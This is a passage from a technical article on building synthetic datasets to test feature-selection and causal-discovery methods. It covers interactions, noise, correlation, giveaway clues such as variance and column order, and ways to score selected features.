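A fifth feature, C, matches the label 75% of the time. A sixth is a coin toss.

If A0 = 1, the label is 1 with probability 5/8. If A0 = 0, the label is 0 with probability 3/4. Guessing that the label equals A0 is therefore right in ½ · 5/8 + ½ · 3/4 = 68.75% of cases, and the same is true for A1, B0 and B1. C is the best single feature, even though A0, A1, B0 and B1 together determine the label.

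| Features known | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.25% |
| A0 | 68.75% |
| C | 75% |
| C and A0 | 75% |
| A0 and A1 | 81.25% |
| A0, A1, B0 and B1 | 100% |

Forward selection picks C first and, if it stops when no single addition improves accuracy, it stops there even with unlimited data. Adding A0, for example, leaves accuracy at 75%. When A0 = 1, the best guess is still whatever C indicates, which is right 75% of the time. When A0 = 0, the label is 0 three times out of four, and seeing C = 1 only raises the chance of a 1 to one half, so C cannot improve the guess. Backward elimination avoids this problem because removing C from the full set does not reduce accuracy, while removing any of the four planted features does.

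Decision trees also choose splits greedily. At the first split, C removes 0.186 bits of uncertainty about the label and A0 removes 0.106, so the tree splits on C and then must learn the formula separately in each branch, from fewer rows. Backward elimination cut C4.5's error rate on CorrAL from 18.8% to 0%. Of the nine datasets John and colleagues tried, only CorrAL and the five-bit parity task showed a significant change in accuracy.

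C is weakly relevant, so selecting it is wrong for the minimal-optimal problem but right for the all-relevant problem.

### The shape of the function

The best-known synthetic data with continuous values are probably Friedman's regression datasets, according to Kamalov, Sulieman and Cherukuri (2022), in *Synthetic Data for Feature Selection*. Friedman's first function is

Y = 10·sin(π·X1·X2) + 20·(X3 − 0.5)² + 10·X4 + 5·X5 + noise.

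The features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the designer can add any number of irrelevant columns. With standard normal noise, the terms compare as follows.

| Term | Variance it adds to the label | Correlation of each feature with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 10·sin(π·X1·X2) | 11.2 | 0.39 for X1, 0.39 for X2 |
| 20·(X3 − 0.5)² | 2.2 | 0 for X3 |
| 10·X4 | 8.3 | 0.58 for X4 |
| 5·X5 | 2.1 | 0.29 for X5 |
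| Noise | 1.0 | |

X3 matters slightly more than X5, but its correlation with the label is zero because moving away from 0.5 in either direction raises the label equally. A correlation filter cannot distinguish X3 from an irrelevant column, however many rows it gets, and neither can a lasso fitted to the raw columns. A decision tree can find X3, and so can a filter based on mutual information, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label, whatever the shape of the relationship.

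The first term of Friedman's function contains a mild interaction. About 84% of the term's variance comes from the separate effects of X1 and X2, so methods that evaluate one feature at a time can find both. The function is therefore a weak test of interaction, although it is a good test of curvature.

The function also determines how strongly each planted feature correlates with the label. Kamalov and colleagues took several of their labels from electronic circuits, and one of these, ORAND, is Y = X1 AND (X2 OR X3). X1 has a correlation of 0.77 with the label, while X2 and X3 each have 0.26. The dataset also contains two columns that imitate the label, matching it 70% of the time, and each has a correlation of 0.39 with it. A filter that scores features by correlation would rank X1 first and these two columns next, ahead of X2 and X3.

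Another circuit dataset, PRC, shows why designers should check the range of the label. Its label is the total resistance R of five resistors in parallel, where 1/R = 1/X1 + … + 1/X5. The resistances are normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviations from 1 to 5. If sampled exactly as described, X5 is negative in about 2% of rows, which is physically impossible. When X5 is near −2.5, the reciprocals sum to nearly zero and the label becomes enormous. One such row among the 500 can distort every correlation in the table.

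### Interaction

Some interactions leave no trace in any single feature. Correlated XOR had this property with yes/no features, and Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection*, built a continuous version called Synergistic Pairs. It has twelve independent standard normal features, and the probability of label 1 is

σ(X1·X2 + X3·X4 + X5·X6),

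where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The other six features are irrelevant. If we know only X1, the product X1·X2 is as likely to be positive as negative, by symmetry, so the probability of label 1 stays at one half. The same holds for any set of features that contains no complete pair. A method has to look at X1 and X2 together before either seems useful.

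The difficulty grows quickly with the number of features in the interaction. The five-bit parity task of John and colleagues had ten features and 100 training rows. *Variable Selection in Data Analysis* (2024), a collection of ten synthetic datasets, includes a similar task called 5D XOR. It also uses five-bit parity and 100 rows, but adds ten negated copies of the planted features and 100 irrelevant features, for a total of 115. Eight methods were tested on it, each set to select five features, and none selected a correct one. One of them was backward elimination, which had succeeded on the ten-feature task, though with a decision tree rather than the support vector machine used here.

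The 100 rows are enough to identify the right features. There are about 153 million ways to choose five of the 115 features. For any set that lacks one of the planted bits and its copies, both labels are equally likely whatever the values of the chosen features, so some rows with identical values will almost certainly have different labels. The chance that any wrong set of five avoids all such conflicts is below one in a trillion. A program that tried every set would therefore find the right one, up to swaps between a feature and its copies. Practical methods fail at the search because a set with four of the five bits looks no better than a set with none.

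A method can miss a feature because the data contain too little evidence for any method to find it, or because the method searches step by step, in which case a different method might find it.

### Rows and irrelevant features

With few rows, irrelevant features correlate with the label by chance, and the largest of these correlations grows with the number of irrelevant features. Kamalov and colleagues reused CorrAL's formula in their ANDOR dataset, which has four planted features, a negated copy of each, two columns that match the label 70% of the time, and 90 irrelevant features. Each planted feature has a true correlation of 0.38 with the label. The largest chance correlation among 90 irrelevant features is typically also about 0.38 with 50 rows, and about 0.6 with 20 rows.

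Their results follow this pattern. They generated ANDOR ten times and ran recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly trains a linear support vector machine and drops the feature with the smallest weight. Six of the eight planted features and copies had a median rank in the top ten with 50 rows, but only one did with 20 rows.

Rows and irrelevant features don't have equal effects. For k irrelevant features and n rows, the largest chance correlation grows roughly like

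√(2·ln k / n).

Quadrupling the number of rows halves the largest correlation that irrelevant features show with the target by chance, while going from 90 irrelevant features to 2,000 raises it by only 30%. Methods that score features one at a time can therefore tolerate very many irrelevant features, as long as each planted feature has some signal of its own.

*A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024) kept the number of rows at 1,000 and increased the total number of features from as few as two to 2,048. In its RING dataset, the label is 1 when the point (X0, X1) lies on a ring, so each feature is informative by itself but not linearly. In XOR, the label depends on which quadrant of a square the point falls in, so neither feature is informative alone. Two more datasets combine these rules, and the larger one adds a noisy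 sum of two further features.

The table shows the percentage of planted features that each method ranked in its top k, where k is the number of planted features, averaged over all dataset sizes. The bottom row, which is not in the paper, gives the average expected from random choice.

| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |
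| TreeSHAP | 100 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 |
| mRMR | 100 | 11.4 | 81.7 | 74.7 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Relief | 40.2 | 72.7 | 37.1 | 43.9 |
| Mutual information | 92.6 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Saliency maps | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 | 53.9 |
| Concrete Autoencoder | 19.7 | 22.7 | 19.2 | 25.8 |
| FSNet | 20.5 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 25.3 |
| Random choice | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 |

TreeSHAP scores features by their contributions to a random forest's predictions. The filter mRMR (minimum redundancy maximum relevance) ranks features higher when they are informative about the label but not about each other. LassoNet is a neural network with a penalty that removes features. Saliency maps score features by how strongly a small change in each one changes a trained network's output. Concrete Autoencoder and FSNet, two neural networks built to select features, did about as well as random choice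 in this test.

The methods failed for different reasons. Random forests did badly on XOR because a first split on a planted feature leaves the class proportions unchanged, so it scores no better than a split on noise. Relief compares each row with its nearest neighbours of the same class and of the other class. It can detect interactions, but with 256 features the two planted ones contribute less than 1% of the squared distance between rows, so the nearest neighbours are close mostly by accident. Neural networks can represent both rules easily, but they can also memorize noise. With 64 irrelevant features and no planted ones, an ordinary network could already fit the labels of all 1,000 rows. Up to 12 hours of automatic tuning per dataset did not prevent the network from failing.

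One result looks puzzling. mRMR did worse than chance on XOR but found most of the planted features in RING+XOR. If it had found only the two ring features, it would have averaged about 58%, not 81.7%. The likely reason is a small change in the formula. To keep the two classes equal in size, Passemiers and colleagues changed the XOR condition in the combined dataset from

(X2 − 0.5)·(0.5 − X3) ≥ 0 to (X2 − 0.5)·(0.5 − X3) ≥ 0.0337.

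The new condition cannot hold for any value of X3 when X2 is within 0.067 of 0.5, but it holds for 43% of X3's values when X2 is 0 or 1. X2 and X3 are therefore now each informative alone. The combined dataset no longer contains a pure interaction, so its scores do not show that a method can find one.

A small sample also makes a wrapper's error estimates unreliable. With 100 rows and a true error rate of 20%, an estimate has a standard error of about four percentage points. John and colleagues found that a single lucky estimate often stopped their searches too early because no later subset could beat it.

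### Noise in the label and noise in the features

Random label noise, such as the relabelling in make_classification, usually leaves the correct list of features unchanged but weakens the evidence for it. If a fraction f of the labels in a balanced two-class dataset is flipped at random, every correlation between a feature and the label shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2f. The number of rows needed to detect a weak correlation grows by about 1/(1 − 2f)². Flipping 20% of the labels requires about 2.8 times as many rows, flipping 30% about 6.3 times, and flipping 40% about 25 times.

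This fits what *Variable Selection in Data Analysis* reports for its two easiest datasets. Most methods performed about as well with up to 20% of the labels changed, but much worse from 30%. Removing up to half of the irrelevant features made little difference. The study concluded that most methods are highly resilient to irrelevant features but not to wrong labels. But the two ranges are hardly comparable, because going from 50 irrelevant features to 100 raises the largest chance correlation by about 8%, while flipping 30% of the labels cuts the true correlations by 60%. Passemiers and colleagues varied the number of features about a thousandfold and found that irrelevant features made most methods fail.

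Many designers add noise before turning a continuous score into a class. They describe its strength by the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the score without noise divided by the variance of the noise. For a normally distributed score and two equally common classes, the noise changes a fraction

arctan(1/√SNR) / π

of the labels. Ratios of 0.25, 1 and 4 correspond to about 35%, 25% and 15% changed labels. These changes are concentrated near the boundary between the classes, whereas random flips also put wrong labels deep inside each class.

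Mori, Ikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-validated feature selection using least-squares support vector machines for binary classification*, used these three ratios to compare seven selection methods for linear classifiers. They used 100 training rows and, in the smaller version, ten features, five of them planted. The best method changed with the noise. At the lower of their two correlation levels, two methods that choose features by cross-validation tied for the best selection at a ratio of 0.25. At ratios of 1 and 4, the best were two versions of logistic regression that penalize each additional feature. A test at only one noise level would not have shown this change.

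Noise in the features can change the answer list as well as the difficulty. In the LED dataset, for example, the seven yes/no features are the segments of a digital display, and the label is the digit shown. Without noise, five segments are enough to identify all ten digits. The bottom and lower-right segments are only weakly relevant, because the other five determine them. If each segment has a small chance of being wrong, every combination can occur and each segment helps to correct errors in the others, so all seven become strongly relevant. A designer who compares methods with and without this noise therefore needs a separate answer list for each case.

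### Correlation between features

Correlation makes it hard to tell which of several similar features the label depends on. Mori and colleagues gave neighbouring columns a correlation of 0.35 or 0.70, falling geometrically for columns further apart. With ten features, every method selected less accurately at the higher correlation, but prediction quality hardly changed. A planted feature's neighbour can partly replace it, so choosing the neighbour instead worsens prediction only slightly but counts as a selection error.

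We can estimate the size of the effect for ordinary linear regression. In a chain of features like this one, correlation ρ multiplies the variance of a typical coefficient's estimate by

(1 + ρ²) / (1 − ρ²),

which is 1.28 for ρ = 0.35 and 2.92 for ρ = 0.70. Estimating the coefficients equally well at the higher level takes about 2.3 times as many rows. This strains methods that rank features by their weights in a linear model. A filter that scores features separately has the opposite trouble, since correlation lifts the scores of irrelevant-looking neighbours along with those of the planted features.

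Exact redundancy is different because more rows don't help. In ANDOR, each planted feature has a negated copy, and Kamalov and colleagues counted the methods' difficulty in separating relevant from redundant features as a weakness. But for the minimal-optimal problem, either the feature or its negated copy should count as correct, as with exact copies.

Proxy Substitution, the second dataset that Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues introduced, lies in between. A hidden normal variable determines the label, and the table contains five noisy readings of it, with noise standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 5. Like any set of independent noisy readings, all five are strongly relevant. But the first contributes a precision (inverse noise variance) of 100, and the last only 0.04. A method that ignores the last reading misses a strongly relevant feature, but the loss would rarely be detectable in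 a realistic sample. Difficulty settings should therefore include the strength of the weakest planted feature as well as the average strength.

### Why to vary one setting at a time

Comparisons usually report an average over many datasets. One such comparison, from 2013, tested seven filters, two embedded methods and two wrappers on eleven synthetic datasets that covered irrelevant features, noise, redundancy, interaction and small samples. *Finding a needle in a haystack* (Morán-Fernández and Bolón-Canedo, 2023) tested seven filters on seven synthetic datasets, including enlarged versions of CorrAL and XOR with 99 features each and only 32 and 50 rows. It compared the filters by their average rank in classification error, with random selection as a baseline.

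They found that a filter that ranks features by their individual mutual information with the label was competitive with more complex filters, and they recommended it when computing time is limited. But two of the seven datasets, XOR and a three-bit parity task, give such a filter no signal. Its average rank therefore depends on how many datasets like these the designers included, and with four instead of two, it might have looked like a poor choice.

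An average over dataset sizes can mislead in the same way. On XOR, LassoNet found both planted features at the nine sizes up to 512 features and neither at the other two, 1,024 and 2,048. Its average of 81.8% could give the impression that it usually finds most of the planted features. For someone with 1,000 rows and a suspected two-way interaction, the size limit is much more useful than the average. The averages also include the smallest datasets, in which every feature is planted and no method can go wrong.

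When several settings change together, nobody can tell which one caused a difference in scores. Eight earlier methods that choose features separately for each row had average F1 scores, a measure of prediction quality, between 82% and 97% on Proxy Substitution but between 48% and 65% on Synergistic Pairs. Interaction surely explains part of that gap, but the labels of Synergistic Pairs are also much noisier. Even someone who knew the formula and all six planted features would predict only about 73% of them correctly. To isolate the effect of interaction, the designer would have to match the noise, for example by comparing X1·X2 with X1 + X2 at the same best possible accuracy.

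The scores on Synergistic Pairs suggest that neural networks did poorly in the 2024 test by Passemiers and colleagues because they had too few rows for the number of features, rather than because they are generally unable to detect interactions. No single feature in Synergistic Pairs carries any signal, so a method that predicts clearly better than chance must be using pairs. Several neural methods predicted that well, and the best, an ensemble from Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues, reached 71%. They had 10,000 rows for twelve features, whereas the networks in the 2024 test had 1,000 rows for up to 2,048 features. The comparison is loose, since the scores on Synergistic Pairs were for predictions and those in the 2024 test were for selected features.

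On the harder datasets of *Variable Selection in Data Analysis*, many methods scored about the same at every noise level, and the study described them as stable. But on the two hardest, most methods found almost nothing even without noise, so their scores had little room to fall. A designer can avoid this floor effect by choosing a baseline at which most methods find some but not all of the planted features, then varying one setting over a range wide enough to make them fail.

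Some settings also have to be varied in pairs, because the effect of one depends on the other. Random forests fail when a pure interaction and many irrelevant features occur together, but neither causes failure alone. They found both planted features in RING with 2,048 features, and they also succeeded on a small XOR dataset. A grid of two functions and eleven dataset sizes is enough to reveal this pattern if the designer reports every cell.

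## Removing clues that give the planted features away

Planted features can differ from irrelevant ones in ways unrelated to the label. They may have a larger variance, for example, or all be in the leftmost columns of the table. A method that responds to such a difference can find the planted features without learning anything about the label. Its score is then weak evidence of how well it would do on data without the clue.

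### Variance in make_classification

If a user asks make_classification for five informative features and leaves the other settings at their defaults, we can derive the variance of each kind of column from the scikit-learn source code.

- A random column is a standard normal variable, so its variance is 1.
- Within a cluster, an informative column is a weighted sum of five independent standard normal variables. The weights are uniform between −1 and 1, so their squares average 1/3, and the expected variance is 5/3.
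- The program then moves each cluster to a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is −1 or 1. If equally many clusters go to each side, this adds 1.

The total is exactly 5/3 + 1, or about 2.67, when the clusters occupy all 32 corners of the five-dimensional cube. The default is only four clusters, and four random corners are often unbalanced. In about 10% of cases, all four have the same value on a given coordinate, and the move adds nothing there. On average the move adds 0.77, for a total of 2.44.

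Redundant columns usually vary even more, because they are weighted sums of columns that already have a high variance.

| Column | Two informative features (all defaults) | Five informative, four clusters | Five informative, 32 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 1.67 | 2.44 | 2.67 |
| Redundant | 1.11 | 4.07 | 4.44 |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are averages over the random weights and corners, and they assume the default cluster separation and no rescaling. With five informative features and 1,000 rows, ranking the columns by variance finds nearly all the informative ones without using the label. About 95% of random columns have a sample variance between 0.91 and 1.09, while an informative column's true variance is below 1.1 less than 1% of the time.

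Only some methods can use this clue. The lasso penalizes large coefficients, and a column with a larger standard deviation needs a smaller coefficient to have the same effect. On unscaled data with four clusters, the penalty for a typical informative column is about 36% smaller than for a random column with the same effect. Methods that measure distances between rows also give more weight to high-variance columns unless the columns are rescaled first. Decision trees are unaffected because their splits depend only on the order of the values in a column.

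The generator can multiply each column by a random number between 1 and 101, which weakens the variance clue but doesn't remove it. An informative column still has a larger variance than a random one about two-thirds of the time. Standardizing each column, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, removes the clue completely. It doesn't change which features are relevant, because it is reversible.

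### Order, shape and correlation

If shuffling is turned off, make_classification puts the informative columns first, followed by the redundant, repeated and random ones. Handwritten generators often produce a similar order because people naturally call the planted features X1, X2 and so on.

Column order matters when scores tie. In Correlated XOR, all five features score zero, so a filter that breaks ties by position and returns two features will pick X1 and X2, which happens to be a correct answer to the minimal-optimal problem.

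Kitson and Constantinou (2022), in *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, measured how column order affects algorithms that learn a network of arrows between variables. They generated data from 16 networks with 8 to 109 variables. Many common algorithms were more sensitive to column order than to sample size, hyperparameters or the function they optimized. The effect was strongest for hill climbing, which changes one arrow at a time. When the two directions of an arrow score equally well, column order decides between them.

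Even standardized columns can differ in shape. In make_classification, an informative column is a mixture of several bell curves, while a random column is a single one. At the default separation, with all 32 corners in use, an informative column's excess kurtosis (a measure of tail weight that is zero for a normal distribution) is about −0.1. That is too small to detect in 1,000 rows, where the standard error is about 0.15. Users can move the clusters further apart to make classification easier, but at three times the default separation, each informative column has two distinct humps and an excess kurtosis of about −1.4, so a histogram is enough to identify it.

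Correlation is a stronger clue, because a single redundant column makes all the informative and redundant columns perfectly predictable from one another. For a random column in a table of 100 rows and 20 columns, linear regression on the other columns explains about 19% of the variance by chance. A test can legitimately include redundancy, but here only the planted features and their substitutes are redundant.

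### How variances gave away causal order

The closest documented case comes from causal discovery, where algorithms infer from a table which variables influence which. Researchers usually test these algorithms on simulated data. They generate a random network of causes and effects, then compute each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that variance in such data tends to increase along the causal order, from causes to effects.

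If A is the only cause of B, with weight w, then

Var(B) = w²·Var(A) + Var(noise in B).

Simulations commonly draw the weight of A's effect on B with an absolute value between 0.5 and 2. Two-thirds of these values exceed 1, and B then always has the larger variance. When the value is below 1, noise can still make B's variance larger. If A has no causes of its own, the probability that B has the larger variance is above 93% at the noise levels used in the study.

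"Beware of the Simulated DAG!" defines varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 0.5 means variance gives no information about the causal order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the paper's simulated datasets.

To measure how much this clue helped, they wrote a simple baseline called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on those before it to decide which arrows to keep. On the raw data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two much more sophisticated algorithms whose results on such data had looked remarkable.

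Standardizing the same data left the baseline no better than a random order and made NOTEARS and the equal-noise version of GOLEM far worse. Both algorithms rely on squared error, which can fall most for the variables with the largest variance, so they tend to prefer arrows pointing to those variables. In the raw data, these are usually the effects. A version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise improved after standardizing, so the clue had distorted the comparison between algorithms as well as inflating some scores. On a real dataset of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57, and the pattern from the simulations did not appear consistently.

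### What standardizing leaves unfixed

Standardizing removes the differences in variance but doesn't change the correlations, which also depend on how the data were generated. In a chain X1 → X2 → X3 → X4 where every weight is 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlations between neighbours are √(1/2), √(2/3) and √(3/4), or about 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. They rise along the chain because each new noise term is a smaller share of the total variance.

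Reisach and colleagues tested this by having an algorithm identify which end of a chain was the start. One rule chose the direction in which variances increased. The other regressed each variable on its neighbour and chose the direction in which the coefficients grew in absolute value. The researchers also tried an earlier repair that rescales the weights inside the generator. For chains of ten variables, the rules identified the correct direction in the following percentages of cases.

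| Rule | Size of weights | Raw data | Standardized | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances | 0.5 to 2 | 99.4 | 50.0 | 79.3 |
| Coefficients | 0.5 to 2 | 93.7 | 97.0 | 69.1 |
| Variances | 0.5 to 0.9 | 73.8 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| Coefficients | 0.5 to 0.9 | 65.0 | 70.7 | 58.5 |

Standardizing the data made the variance rule no better than chance but made the coefficient rule more accurate. On standardized data, the coefficients are the correlations between neighbours, while on raw data they also reflect the random weights. Smaller weights weakened both clues without removing them.

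Later work found similar clues in more general networks. In *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) sorted variables by R², the share of a variable's variance that all the others explain. This share also tends to rise along the causal order, and rescaling a column doesn't change it. They simulated 1,000 networks of 20 variables and standardized the data. Where the R² order was close to the causal order, sorting by R² matched or beat established algorithms.

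*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) standardized each variable during generation, before computing its effects, and found that R² no longer revealed the variables' causal order in common settings. But *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) found that such data had a mild R² pattern in the opposite direction, which was stronger in denser networks. It recommended designing the whole sampling procedure deliberately instead of removing one artefact at a time.

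Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, sorted variables by how many others they correlate with. An effect normally correlates with every variable its causes correlate with, and possibly more, so this number does not fall from cause to effect. In random networks with roughly one to five arrows per variable, a common range in published tests, it usually rises. Because this clue comes from the network's structure, generators designed to remove the variance and R² patterns hardly affected it.

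### Permuting, matching and label-blind baselines

Column order is the easiest clue to remove. After generating the data, the designer reorders the columns using a separate random permutation for each dataset and applies the same permutation to the list of planted features. Running a method on several permutations of one dataset also shows whether its selection depends on column order.

Variance, shape and correlation are best handled together. The designer can copy the whole block of planted and redundant columns and shuffle the copy's rows, keeping each row of the block intact. The copied columns are then irrelevant, because their values are paired with labels from unrelated rows, but they have the same variances, shapes and correlations with one another as the originals. With nine such copies of a 20-column block, the table has 200 columns, and a method that ignores the label will be correct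 in only 10% of its choices on average. Shuffling each column separately would preserve the variances and shapes but destroy the correlations.

A designer can't anticipate every clue, so the test should also include baselines that never see the label. Useful ones rank the columns by

- position in the table
- variance
- kurtosis
- R² in a regression on all the other columns
- the number of other columns they correlate with.

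If any of these baselines clearly beats random choice, the data contain a clue. Suppose each of 100 datasets has 20 columns, five of them planted, and a baseline selects five columns from each. Random choice would find an average of 1.25 planted features per dataset, with a standard error of about 0.09, so an average above roughly 1.4 would be suspicious. Low values can be clues too, so the designer should check both ends of each ranking.

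The designer can also shuffle the labels and rerun the methods under test. Shuffling breaks the link between features and label but leaves the rest of the table unchanged, so a method that still finds the planted features more often than chance must be using a clue. This check can show that a particular method isn't using a clue even when the baselines show that one exists.

Matching planted and irrelevant features on every property can remove patterns that a method could legitimately use, since relevant features in real data may well vary more or correlate more than irrelevant ones. Reisach and colleagues accepted in their 2021 paper that algorithms should use variances if these carry information about causal order in practice. A designer who keeps such a pattern should state it as an assumption and report the label-blind score alongside the others.

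### The generators in CRAFT-GBM

In *CRAFT-GBM*, Kuok, Zhou and colleagues (2026) document their data generators in unusual detail. Their method trains gradient-boosted trees faster by searching only the most promising columns. Gradient-boosted trees are decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They tested the method on ten public datasets and four kinds of synthetic data, each with 2,000 columns and 100,000 training rows.

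Every synthetic dataset has its own random column order, shared by its training, validation and test sets. The order matters because one version of the method breaks some ties in favour of the column with the smaller identifier. Without the shuffling, the planted features would come first in most of these datasets and could win such ties.

The generators differ in how well they hide the planted features in other respects.

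| Dataset | Planted or redundant columns | Variance and shape | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse 1: mostly zeros, otherwise normal values | 100 | Same for all columns | None |
| Sparse 2: 100 categorical variables, each turned into 20 yes/no columns | 100 | Same for all columns | Same within every group of 20 |
| Dense 1: Friedman's function | 5 | Same for all columns | None |
| Dense 2: make_classification | 20 | Differ | Only among the 20 |

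Sparse 2 is a particularly good design. Five of the 100 categorical variables determine the probability of each label, and the other 95 have exactly the same structure, so their columns correlate with one another in the same way.

Dense 2 has five informative and 15 redundant columns. It uses all 32 corners and no rescaling, so the expected variances are those calculated above: 2.67 for informative columns, 4.44 for redundant ones and 1 for random ones. With 100,000 rows, the sample variance of a random column rarely differs from 1 by more than 0.01. Even after the columns are permuted, ranking by variance alone would on average put more than 19 of the 20 informative and redundant columns ahead of all 1,980 random ones.

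The clue does not undermine the published comparison. Kuok and colleagues compared training time and prediction error, not the recovery of planted features, and all their methods use decision trees, which ignore a column's scale. Anyone who reuses Dense 2 to compare feature-selection methods should standardize the columns and add irrelevant blocks with the same correlations, because with standardizing alone, the 20 columns would still be the only ones predictable from the rest of the table.

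## Scoring the selected features and comparing methods fairly

The designer can use precision and recall to compare the features a method selected with the list of correct features. Precision is the share of the selected features that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct features that the method selected.

Statisticians often use the false discovery proportion, which is the share of selected features that are wrong. It equals one minus precision, and by convention it is zero when a method selects nothing. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of this proportion over many datasets from the same generator, and power is the average recall. The proportion can vary a lot between datasets. For example, a method with an FDR of 10% might select no wrong features in 80 datasets out of 100, while in each of the other 20, half of its selected features might be wrong.

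Neither FDR nor recall means much alone, because a method that selects nothing has an FDR of zero and one that selects every column has a recall of 1.

### One selection, two scores

Suppose a table has 20 features. Two are strongly relevant, three are interchangeable copies and so weakly relevant, and 15 are irrelevant. Method A returns the two strong features and one of the copies. Method B returns all five relevant features. For the minimal-optimal problem, a correct answer contains both strong features and exactly one copy, no matter which.

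| Method | Minimal-optimal: precision | Minimal-optimal: recall | All-relevant: precision | All-relevant: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each method is perfect for one problem and flawed for the other, so ranking them is meaningless until the designer specifies which problem the test covers. If the answer list for the minimal-optimal problem wrongly names one specific copy and A returns another, A's precision and recall both drop to two-thirds.

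The standard definition of a false discovery implies another answer list. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, count a selected feature as false if it does not appear in the true model, which in a linear model means its true coefficient is zero. For jointly Gaussian features without exact redundancy, this answer list contains only the strongly relevant features. A noisy copy of a planted feature then counts as a false discovery, although it is a correct answer to the all-relevant problem.

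Some researchers count groups of features instead. *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (2016) defines a group FDR, the expected share of selected groups that are false. If the three copies form one group and each strong feature forms its own, A and B both select three correct groups and score the same. Group scoring suits a user who doesn't care how many of the copies are selected.

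Accuracy, the share of all features that a method correctly classifies as relevant or irrelevant, is a poor measure here. A method that selects no features would still be 75% accurate in the example, and 99.5% accurate on a table with five relevant features out of 1,000. *A Novel Evaluation Methodology for Supervised Feature Ranking Algorithms* (Overschie, 2021) proposes accuracy for evaluating selected sets.

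### A score with three parts

Belanche and González (2011), in *Review and Evaluation of Feature Selection Algorithms in Synthetic Problems*, combined the different kinds of error into one number. They put interchangeable features into groups, and a correct answer contains exactly one feature from each relevant group. Their score is a weighted average of three parts:

- **Relevance:** the share of relevant groups with at least one selected member.
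- **Irrelevance:** one minus the share of the irrelevant features that the method selected.
- **Redundancy:** one minus the share of surplus copies that the method selected, counting only groups it found. If those groups have no surplus copies, this part is zero.

The weights penalize missing a relevant feature most, then adding an irrelevant one, then adding a redundant one. In the least extreme setting, these penalties are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 2. For the 20-feature example, this gives weights of 0.27 for relevance, 0.67 for irrelevance and 0.06 for redundancy.

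| Selection | Score |
|---|---|
| Two strong features and one copy (method A) | 1 |
| All five relevant features (method B) | 0.94 |
| The two strong features only | 0.85 |
| Nothing | 0.67 |
| All 20 features | 0.27 |

The order is sensible for the minimal-optimal problem, but the values are hard to interpret. Selecting no features scores 0.67 because it avoids 15 irrelevant features. With only five irrelevant features, it would score 0.41. Comparing scores from tables with different numbers of irrelevant features therefore requires a baseline. For the all-relevant problem, the designer would have to drop the redundancy part and count every relevant feature separately.

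The groups also work only when redundant features are copies, as in Belanche and González's data, so they don't suit the linear combinations that make_classification produces. A designer can instead count how many of the selected columns are linearly independent. With three informative columns and one redundant one, any three of the four then get full marks, and selecting all four adds one redundant feature.

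Belanche and González also showed why a classifier's accuracy cannot replace such a score. They ran a forward-selection wrapper on ten samples of 600 rows from one problem, which had 24 relevant features, 12 redundant copies and 24 irrelevant features. The accuracy of the classifier, naive Bayes, stayed between 0.858 and 0.884, but the scores ranged from 0.412 to 0.730. The best-scoring run selected 30 relevant or redundant features and 19 irrelevant ones, with an accuracy of 0.876. The worst-scoring run selected only five relevant or redundant features and two irrelevant ones, with an accuracy of 0.880. An engineer who wanted a predictor that needs few features would prefer the second result, so the ranking of the runs depends on which qualities the score is designed to favour.

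### When the designer's list is only a reference

Sometimes the designer of a synthetic dataset knows how every column was made but not which set of features is best. In one such case, *Objective-Induced Bias and Search Dynamics in Multiobjective Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Cherpitel, Bäck and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that select features without labels, balancing the quality of a set against its size. Its datasets contain informative features generated with make_classification, linear and nonlinear transformations of them, noisy copies, and two kinds of noise.

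They used the set of informative features as their reference but called it the "naive ground truth", because some of the transformed features might be more compact or more predictive than the originals. For example, if a label depends only on X1 + X2 and the table has a column with that sum, that column can replace both X1 and X2.

They also recorded which informative features went into each derived column. This helped them interpret one result in which the selected sets lacked informative feature 1 but included feature 80, which they had derived from it. Scoring by exact matches would count this as one missed feature and one false discovery, although the selection had kept the information. The noise columns are the safest part of their reference, because a good selection should exclude them whichever other columns it includes.

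### Scoring a ranking at every cut-off

Many methods return a ranking instead of a set. A designer who knows the relevant features can cut the ranking after every position and draw an ROC curve, which plots the share of relevant features above the cut against the share of irrelevant features above it. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so random rankings average 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

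The area under the curve suits the all-relevant problem. Suppose a method ranks the two strong features and one copy first, then the 15 irrelevant features, and the other two copies last. The filter mRMR, which penalizes overlap between features, can produce such a ranking. The top three features are a perfect answer to the minimal-optimal problem, but the area under the curve is only 0.6 because 45 of the 75 relevant–irrelevant pairs are in the right order.

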